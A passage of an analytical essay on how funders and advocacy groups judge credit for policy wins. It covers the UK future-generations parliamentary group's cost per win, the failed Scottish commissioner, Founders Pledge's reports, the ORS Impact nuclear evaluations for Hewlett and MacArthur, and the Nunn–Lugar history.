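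The manifesto passage the group quoted doesn't promise a commissioner either. The group found the plan for one among the responsibilities of Patrick Harvie, one of two Green politicians whom the SNP brought into government after the election. An evaluator would want to know whether the Greens had asked for it.

Suppose the parliamentary group and the Alliance were the only two campaigns. Each would have a counterfactual percentage of 100% if the SNP needed to hear from both, and 0% if either would have been enough. Each would have a Shapley value of one half in both cases. The group's 95% is plausible only if the Alliance would almost certainly have failed alone. The group did argue that no other organisation was speaking up for future generations in particular, but this supports its credit for the commissioner better than its credit for the bill.

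The group attributed the 95% to itself, "especially" to Whitford. But donors were funding the secretariat, and Whitford had already wanted to introduce a bill of her own. If the secretariat and Whitford were both necessary and the evaluator counts them separately, half of the 95% goes to her.

### What happened to the commissioner

The Scottish Government consulted on a bill and a commissioner in December 2023, but left the bill out of its programme in September 2024 and never introduced it. Carnegie UK (2025), a foundation that had campaigned for the law, wrote that the government had "reneged".

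That left a bill that Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced on 27 March 2025. It would have created a commissioner and required public bodies to consider wellbeing and sustainable development. Cook (2025), in *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, records that the government at first chose to support Boyack's bill instead of its own. By September 2025 the government opposed the bill, arguing that it could achieve the same aims by reforming the National Performance Framework, its existing set of national goals.

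Members of the Scottish Parliament had also agreed in September 2025 not to create any more commissioners that mainly advocate for a cause, according to the Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025). Boyack's commissioner would have cost an estimated £0.7 million to £1.7 million a year to run. The committee examining the bill supported its aims but found it hard to see how public bodies could carry it out without confusion and duplication.

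On 22 January 2026, the Scottish Parliament rejected the bill by 91 votes to 25, with 13 members not voting. The SNP voted against it despite its manifesto promise, as Pickering reported for a local news site in *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill*.

In the group's review, published five weeks before that vote, weeatquince described the commissioner as still possible but somewhat unlikely. A "low" impact rating was reasonable then, but it is generous now, because Scotland has neither the commissioner nor the law. So far, the group's largest counterfactual percentage is for a promise that the government broke. The government has continued with its alternative. In September 2026 it confirmed new national goals, one of which is an environment "protected and restored" for future generations, according to its *National Performance Framework*. A future government could still create a commissioner, and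 Boyack has asked for one.

### The cost of a win

In 2021, the group told its donors that it could produce a major policy success for every £35,000. That is roughly the secretariat's cost divided by three wins: the Lords committee, the promise to review risk assessment and the Scottish plan. The secretariat cost £38,000 from March 2019 to May 2020 and £63,500 from June 2020 to June 2021, a total of £101,500, or about £33,800 per win.

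This gives the group full credit for each win. The revised scores give different answers, which also depend on whether the merged UK item counts as one win or two.

| How the evaluator counts wins | UK item as one win | UK item as two wins |
|---|---|---|
| Every win in full | 2 wins, £50,800 each | 3 wins, £33,800 each |
| Revised counterfactual percentages | 1.62 wins, £62,700 each | 2.29 wins, £44,300 each |
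| Revised attribution shares | 0.95 wins, £106,800 each | 1.45 wins, £70,000 each |
| Revised attribution shares, without Scotland | 0.5 wins, £203,000 each | 1 win, £101,500 each |

With the revised attribution shares, a win therefore cost two to three times as much as the group had claimed. The UK item counts as two wins if a win is a decision, since the House of Lords and the government each made one, but as one if a win is an improvement in how Britain assesses risk, which is presumably what donors cared about. Counting two wins also assumes that the group's 50% share applies to each decision separately, when its share was probably higher for the Lords committee's decision and lower for the government's promise.

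Even the attribution shares may be too generous, because they assume that the government would have done nothing without outside pressure. If it might have acted anyway, there is less credit to share. The group's counterfactual percentages limit how much less. If the UK changes had a 67% chance of failing without this one group, they had at least that chance of failing without any outside group, assuming that none of the groups did harm. Multiplying each attribution share by its counterfactual percentage therefore gives the least credit consistent with the group's own scores, which is 0.76 wins at £133,100 each, or 1.10 wins at £92,500 each if the UK item counts twice.

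The costs are probably too low as well. The *APPG on Future Generations impact report* estimated that the first period would have cost about £80,000 if staff had been paid what they could have earned elsewhere. Using that figure and leaving the second period unchanged, the cost per win by attribution share is £151,100 or £99,000. It is also unclear whether the £63,500 includes the risk management paper, because the group's list of staff time includes it but the group said a separate grant had paid for it.

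All these figures give every win equal weight, although the group rated the Scottish plan below the UK changes. They also stop in June 2021, just after a run of successes. The group warned in the *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* that its results might regress to the mean, and they did. It had a full-time member of staff for most of the next two and a half years, but weeatquince lists only one key impact for that period, a cross-party group on strategic foresight in Ukraine's parliament. A donor who gave £35,000 in the summer of 2021 would therefore not have got the further change in British policy they expected.

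## How funders judge the advocates they pay for

A funder's staff forecast what a grant might achieve before they pay it, and someone may evaluate what it achieved afterwards. Because a campaign can lose after a careful forecast or win after a careless one, a funder that judges its forecasts by one or two results will mostly reward luck.

The people who judge a grant may also have a stake in the result. The person who chose the grant would like it to succeed, the organisation that received it wants another grant, and an outside evaluator may want another contract. Their conclusions therefore deserve less trust when the evidence is weak, even if they are honest.

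### Forecasts before the grant

Redstone Strategy Group, a consulting firm, described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review a forecasting method it had developed with the Hewlett Foundation, a large California funder, and several other organisations. The forecaster scores nine conditions from 1 to 5, including whether events have created demand for the policy, whether it has powerful supporters inside government, and whether the responsible agency can carry it out. The scores give separate likelihoods that the policy will get on the agenda, be adopted and be implemented. The forecaster then multiplies these likelihoods, so a low one can make the campaign's overall chance of success low even when the other two are high.

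Suppose a proposal has an 80% chance of getting on the agenda, then a 50% chance of adoption, then a 50% chance of implementation. Its overall chance is 20%. A campaign that raises the chance of adoption to 75% would raise the overall chance to 30%, a contribution of 10 percentage points. If the chance of implementation were only 10%, the same campaign would contribute 2 points. A funder using this method on the US Act of 2022 would have had to estimate how likely FEMA was to write the plans the Act required.

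Hewlett used the method to choose where to support campaigns for clean electricity. After interviewing experts, Redstone estimated a 90% chance that one state would raise its renewable energy requirement if Hewlett made its grants. It attributed 50 percentage points of that to the grants, which implies a 40% chance without them. If the state then raised the requirement, the chance that the grants were necessary would be 1 − 0.4/0.9, or about 56%, so Hewlett could not have claimed full credit.

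Redstone acknowledges that such estimates generally have large margins of error, and it had an interest in promoting a method it helped invent. But a funder that records its forecasts can check them later by seeing whether about 70% of the campaigns it gave a 70% chance of success succeeded. This requires dozens of campaigns and an honest record of the failures.

### Founders Pledge and Global Shield

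Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, the web page of the fund that supported Global Shield, lists six factors that the fund's managers consider: counterfactual impact, work with trusted partners, avoiding harm, filling funding gaps, the strength of the organisation, and opportunities that won't last. The page gives no weights or probabilities for these factors. The fund also makes "hits-based bets", which are uncertain but could do a great deal of good. That is a reasonable way to fund work on catastrophic risk, but it means that nobody can tell from a run of failures whether the managers chose well or badly.

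The counterfactual impact of a funder's grant depends on whether the organisation would have found the money elsewhere and whether the policy would have changed without the organisation. Suppose an organisation raises a law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, but there is a 50% chance that another donor would have paid for the same work. The grant then raises the law's chance of passing by only 5 points.

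Six Founders Pledge members and the fund gave Global Shield $550,000. *Reducing global risks*, Founders Pledge's impact report for 2024, says the money met an urgent funding gap and let the team continue its work and launch the organisation. The report doesn't estimate how likely the team was to fold without the money. Open Philanthropy recommended about four times as much for Global Shield. A small grant can matter a great deal if it keeps an organisation running until a larger funder steps in, but much less if the larger funder would have stepped in sooner without it.

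The report's claims about results vary in how much they say about cause.

| Claim in the 2024 report | What it says about cause | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Members "have helped enact better government policies" | They contributed to policies that the sentence doesn't name | A list of the policies |
| "After the summit, RAND published its assessment" | Nothing, only the order of events | A draft from before the summit, to see what changed |
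| Global Shield "worked with Congress to mandate a new review" of plans to keep the government running | Global Shield took part | The name of the law and a dated draft of the clause |
| Founders Pledge "enabled" the Pacific Forum, a research institute, to restart US–China nuclear talks | The talks needed the money | The institute's budget and any other offers of funding |

The sentence about RAND is true, but it doesn't show that the summit led to the assessment, as readers might infer. RAND announced the assessment within two months of the summit, so it had probably done most of the work beforehand. The summit did bring members of Congress together with people from FEMA and RAND to discuss carrying out the 2022 Act, which was useful follow-up work. If FEMA had then started on the missing plans, Founders Pledge would have had an outcome to report.

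The claim about keeping the government running is more interesting because Congress had cut a similar review from the 2022 bill, so getting one back in would be a real achievement. But the report gives no bill number, date or sponsor, and "worked with Congress to mandate" could mean that Global Shield drafted the clause, supported someone else's or was still asking for one.

Founders Pledge's report for 2025, *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, doesn't mention Global Shield or say what became of the review. Most of its claims concern talks, research and training. It says a $250,000 grant "contributed towards launching" a dialogue between the US, Russia and China, and that experts who could respond to a future threat are "more likely to exist" because of the programme. These claims are more careful, but they describe activity and capacity, and the report names no government decision that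 changed. Its headline figures are $10.8 million received, 15 grantees and 277% growth in giving.

Founders Pledge chooses the grants, reports on them and uses the reports to raise more money. A donor should therefore treat the reports as lists of claims to check, just like an advocate's own impact report. The simplest improvement would be for Founders Pledge to follow up on the previous year's claims in each new report.

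### One judgement that looked like two

Giving What We Can once recommended the UK parliamentary group for future generations because Founders Pledge had found it cost-effective. Giving What We Can doesn't evaluate individual charities itself, so its recommendation added almost no evidence to Founders Pledge's. A donor who saw both recommendations could easily have thought that two organisations had checked the group's record.

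Compared with the group's own report, the retelling also made the group's part in the Lords committee sound larger and its part in the government's promise to review risk assessment sound smaller. Giving What We Can says only that the group's paper "likely played a role" in that promise.

Giving What We Can later started investigating the evaluators it relied on, and now recommends only organisations backed by evaluators it has decided to trust. This is a sensible reform. Giving What We Can no longer recommends the group, though it still accepts donations for it. It attributes this change to its choice of evaluators and cites no new finding about the group. Its page on the group still credits the group with the Scottish Government's commitment to a Future Generations Commissioner and doesn't mention that the plan failed.

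### What Longview and Coefficient Giving publish

Longview, which advises large donors, publishes an annual report on its Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors and made six grants. This was at most about 3% of the more than $50 million Longview directed that year. Longview also runs private funds, including one on nuclear weapons policy, and sends reports on these only to their donors. It says this allows it to support riskier or confidential projects. Secrecy may well be necessary for some diplomatic work, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results unless they have already given.

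Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has published research on what other foundations achieved, including a history of the 1991 Nunn–Lugar Act. It hadn't made the grants it studied, so it had less reason to overstate their effects. But a funder that plans to spend heavily on policy still has some interest in finding that such spending works.

### Two evaluations by the same firm

The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations both hired ORS Impact, an evaluation firm, to study their nuclear programmes. The firm's verdict was fairly positive on one and discouraging on the other, partly because it asked different questions about each.

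| | Hewlett's Nuclear Security Initiative | MacArthur's Nuclear Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 128 grants, $24.7 million, 2008–2014 | 228 grants, $100.8 million, 2014–2020 |
| Goals | More than 100 specific policy targets | End production of material usable in nuclear weapons and eliminate stockpiles |
| Main question | Where did the grants make a difference? | Was the programme on course for its goals for 2025 and 2030? |
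| Interviews | 35, including 15 with grantees | 146, including 87 with grantees |
| Main finding | Contributed to a treaty and a code for nuclear exporters | Contributed to some national policies, but with no clear path to its main goals |

ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) deliberately did not judge the initiative a success or failure. The report's main example of influence was New START, a US–Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which the US Senate approved in 2010. Hewlett had funded advocates as well as researchers, trained them to communicate better, and paid the Ploughshares Fund to coordinate the campaign. People in the field told ORS Impact that approval had been far from certain and that this arrangement had helped. ORS Impact concluded that Hewlett was probably not the only cause of the approval.

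This is a plausible contribution claim, but other organisations also took credit for the treaty. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) calls the treaty's negotiation one of the greatest successes of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank with the same founder, because Rose Gottemoeller ran the Endowment's Moscow centre before becoming the chief US negotiator. The centre may have helped to prepare her, but the Corporation is crediting her former employer with work she later did for the government.

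The code for nuclear exporters has a similar problem. People told ORS Impact that it was "unique" to Hewlett, while the Carnegie document presents it as the Endowment's initiative and doesn't mention Hewlett. Both accounts could be right, since Hewlett was funding the Endowment, but a donor who added the two organizations' successes together would count the code twice.

ORS Impact compared policy change to an iceberg, with laws and treaties at the top and relationships, skills and shared ideas below the waterline. This comparison helps explain why a campaign can make progress for years without a visible result, but it also makes failure hard to detect. Grantees first told the evaluators that their work on US–China relations and NATO had stalled. When questioned further, they described hidden progress, such as a more common language for discussing nuclear security. That progress may have been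 real, but grantees depend on funding and can usually name some progress when an interviewer asks.

Hewlett's own monitoring was even less reliable. Its programme officers found that more than 80% of the grants had met their targets, but ORS Impact doubted that grantees had reported candidly, because admitting failure could have cost them future funding. About 60% of lobbying campaigns in Washington fail to change policy, so many of the grants probably had easy targets, reports that overstated success, or both.

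The evaluation came too late to help the Hewlett Foundation decide whether to continue the programme. The foundation says it commissioned the work while winding the programme down. Other funders told ORS Impact that Hewlett's departure had been abrupt and that they felt excluded from the decision. *The Legacy of a Philanthropic Exit* (Gienapp, Reisman and colleagues, 2017), which the evaluators wrote with people who had worked for Hewlett, reports that the findings still informed how Hewlett planned later exits and measured other temporary programmes.

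ORS Impact also recommended that funders treat evaluators as continuing partners who help adjust plans, rather than as outsiders who judge the work at the end. Advice during a programme is probably more useful than advice after it, but the recommendation also favours firms that sell long contracts. MacArthur hired ORS Impact as a continuing partner in November 2017.

### What MacArthur learned and did

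MacArthur's goals were a stable system of treaties, rules and norms to control nuclear weapons by 2025, and an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. In *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) found no clear path to either goal and judged the system of treaties and norms "considerably weaker" than when the programme began.

They also found that grantees had contributed to four national decisions or plans in the US, Japan and Finland. These included the closure of an American plutonium facility and research on submarine fuel that would be harder to use in weapons. The facility's soaring cost is an obvious alternative explanation for its closure, so the evidence that grantees contributed calls for caution here too.

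The evaluators distinguished gains that improve a situation, gains that keep it stable and "palliative" gains that slow its decline. Most of the progress on treaties and diplomacy was palliative, such as keeping unofficial talks going while governments abandoned agreements. Palliative gains may be valuable, but they are especially hard to prove, because that requires showing that a bad situation would otherwise have been worse.

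Gienapp and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the lack of progress. The political environment may have been too hostile, the data may have missed some of the programme's effects, or the theory of change may have had gaps. A funder would respond differently to each, by waiting for a better moment, gathering more evidence or changing its strategy. The evaluation couldn't show which explanation was right.

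The evidence came mainly from people with a stake in the programme. The evaluators did 87 interviews with grantees and 14 with congressional fellows from a programme that MacArthur supported, which together made up 69% of the interviews. Only 21 interviews were with government officials, and the evaluators found most of those officials through grantees. The methods annex with these details (MacArthur Foundation, 2021) includes a warning that grantees and fellows might overstate their influence to keep their funding. Foundation staff also reviewed the interview questions and advised on whom to approach.

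Even so, Gienapp and colleagues concluded that MacArthur's $100.8 million programme was not on course, and MacArthur published the evaluation. Because this conclusion came from friendly sources, it is more credible than a favourable one would have been. MacArthur's later summary, *Nuclear Challenges*, was more positive, saying the evaluation found that grantees had "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". Gienapp and colleagues had found useful contributions, but struggled to connect the grants to the number of nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed countries.

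MacArthur then left the field, ending the programme after about $30 million in final grants. Valerie Chang, a managing director, told Inside Philanthropy that one reason was the lack of a "line of sight" to the main goal (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*). But the foundation had warned that the evaluation did not assess the wider field or grantees' work in general, and had called any broader application of the findings "a misuse of this report".

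MacArthur may have had other good reasons to leave, and it said the evaluation was only one of several inputs. But evidence that one strategy would miss its deadline doesn't show that all nuclear grants are a poor use of money. If the grants were slowing a dangerous decline, their value depended on how much faster things would get worse without them.

MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) provides some evidence about the exit of what had been the largest foundation left in the field. Of ten established organisations that received final grants to help them survive, nearly half found at least some replacement funding, but most worried about keeping up their work. The evaluators rated the final programme on a scale from "no progress" to "good progress", so they could not use it to record that a grant, or the exit itself, had made things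 worse.

A funder's departure is also a chance to test its earlier claims. If the unofficial talks it paid for continue at the same level, its money was less necessary than it thought. If they stop, the money was necessary, but the talks may still not have changed any government's policy.

### Nunn–Lugar after two decades

In late 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar won support for a law that committed $400 million to helping secure and dismantle them. By 2009, the programme had helped to eliminate 7,514 warheads. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had helped pay for a study of the danger that the physicist Ashton Carter led at Harvard.

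In a 2004 account quoted in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), the foundation called the study "instrumental" in the law's development. In 2012, it went further and wrote that the study "in turn led to" the law. Soskis wrote his history for Open Philanthropy, using memoirs, foundation reports, a doctoral dissertation and other studies.

These sources provide the kind of evidence that is missing for the US Act of 2022. On 13 November 1991, Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdrew an earlier bill for lack of support. On 19 November, Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar, then stayed to draft a new bill with three of their aides. Two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate approved the new bill 86 to 8 before the end of the month, and several senators who had opposed the earlier bill voted for it. Nunn and Lugar later wrote that Carter's analysis had persuaded their colleagues.

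An outside researcher helped write the law, and the sponsors said that his work won votes. That is nearly conclusive evidence that he contributed, but other things besides the briefing changed that month. Lugar's involvement gave the plan Republican support, and the new bill focused more narrowly on weapons. Soviet officials and experts had also come to Washington to ask for help and, according to the dissertation, did more than anyone else to convey the urgency.

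The senators were also interested before the briefing. Nunn had returned from Moscow in August worried about the weapons, and the senators' staff were already working on a similar plan. Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly. Carnegie's money may therefore have sped up the law's passage rather than made it possible. A few months could have mattered a great deal, since the Soviet Union dissolved two weeks after the President signed the law.

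Carnegie may have influenced Nunn's interest, though. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, which draws on oral histories, notes that Nunn and Lugar sat on a five-person steering committee with Carnegie's president, David Hamburg. The foundation had been bringing American and Soviet experts together since the early 1980s. Those meetings may have shaped the senators' views, or Hamburg may have invited them because they already agreed with him.

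Carnegie must also share the credit with other funders. MacArthur had given $5 million in 1989 to the Brookings Institution, a think tank involved in the research. A few accounts also mention the W. Alton Jones Foundation. A Carnegie officer's account, published by Open Philanthropy (2014), instead named the Ford Foundation alongside Carnegie and MacArthur. Soskis couldn't determine how much credit each funder deserved.

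Judging influence in hindsight also has weaknesses. Carter and his colleague William Perry dated the Senate vote to 28 November, while a National Defense University study gives 25 November. Accounts also differ on whose office hosted the first briefing. These discrepancies are minor, but people who forget a date can also forget who suggested an idea. Much of the evidence comes from participants and foundations with reason to be proud of the result, and historians chose this case because it succeeded. A publication by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, describes the evidence for foundations' success in spreading their ideas as "often fragmentary". Histories of meetings that didn't change policy would help, but foundations have little reason to pay for them.

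### Judging whole portfolios

Teles and Schmitt proposed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders judge the total return on all their grants instead of judging each grant separately. They compared good advocacy funding to spread betting, in which a few notable successes make up for many failures.

Judging a fund by all its grants together corrects for the habit of celebrating wins and ignoring what the failures cost. It also protects funders who take sensible risks. But the results are weak evidence of skill. If a fund makes 20 independent grants, each with a 5% chance of changing a policy, there is a 36% chance that none will succeed. If each grant had only a 1% chance, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one success.

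A funder that judges its grants as a portfolio still has to judge single wins, because one win may account for nearly all the portfolio's value. Suppose a fund spends $10 million, and one grantee helps to pass a law worth $100 million in reduced harm. The verdict on the whole portfolio then depends on how much credit the evaluator gives the fund for that law. The fund returns $10 for every dollar spent if it gets full credit, but only 50 cents if it gets 5%.

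The funder can also influence the result by deciding where the portfolio begins and ends. Before the programme that ORS Impact evaluated, MacArthur had spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades. The research behind Nunn–Lugar might justify all of that spending, but an evaluator who starts in 2015 leaves it out and has much less success to count. For a portfolio review to be fair, the funder needs to set its boundaries before knowing the results and should publish each failure separately so that one famous success can't hide them.

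### Judging organisations

Teles and Schmitt also wanted funders to judge organisations by their influence and their ability to adapt. This suits advocacy better than holding a group to a plan that events have made obsolete. It can also reveal benefits that wouldn't appear in a list of wins, such as training young staff who then do well elsewhere.

But a capable organisation can work on a problem nobody could solve, or receive credit for decisions officials had already made. Evaluators would have to rely heavily on reputation. Teles and Schmitt warn that groups competing for the same money may judge each other too harshly. In a small field, a funder's support can also improve a group's reputation, which then seems to confirm that the funder chose well.

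Organisations in this field may not last long enough to judge. The fund that lobbied for the 2022 Act dissolved the following year, and the UK parliamentary group lost its secretariat. The people involved often moved to other groups, so a funder that judges only organisations could lose track of who did the work. Judging individuals would solve that problem, but it would favour people grantmakers already know.

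### Reviews after five and ten years

Teles and Schmitt recommended using the longest feasible time horizon. A funder could, for example, require reviews five and ten years after each claimed win. Later reviews can catch broken promises, such as the one about the Scottish commissioner, and laws that nobody carries out. Officials may also speak more freely after leaving government, and archives may open.

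Judging a campaign at a fixed date can still be misleading. Five years after the Senate approved New START, the treaty looked like a lasting success. After ten years, it was at risk of expiring. It expired in February 2026, after fifteen years in force. That later history matters for judging the treaty's value, but it doesn't show that the campaign for Senate approval failed.

For the US Act of 2022, reviewers could check at five years, in December 2027, whether the civilian strategy exists. A ten-year review in December 2032 would come one year before the second risk assessment is due, so it would miss the best test of whether the work had become routine. When a policy sets its own deadlines, reviewers should therefore time their reviews to match them.

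Delay also makes causes harder to identify. People forget, organisations close, and other groups do more of the work, as happened when the UK parliamentary group revised its own scores. An evaluator should collect drafts, emails and interviews soon after the decision, then use the later reviews mainly to judge whether the policy lasted and reduced the risk.

Someone also has to pay for the later reviews. MacArthur set a 2030 deadline for an agreement on weapons-usable material but closed its nuclear programme in 2024, and a foundation that has left a field has little reason to study it. A funder can set aside money for later reviews when it makes the grants. One per cent of MacArthur's $100.8 million would have been about $1 million, enough for an outside evaluator to interview many retired officials who had never received a MacArthur grant.
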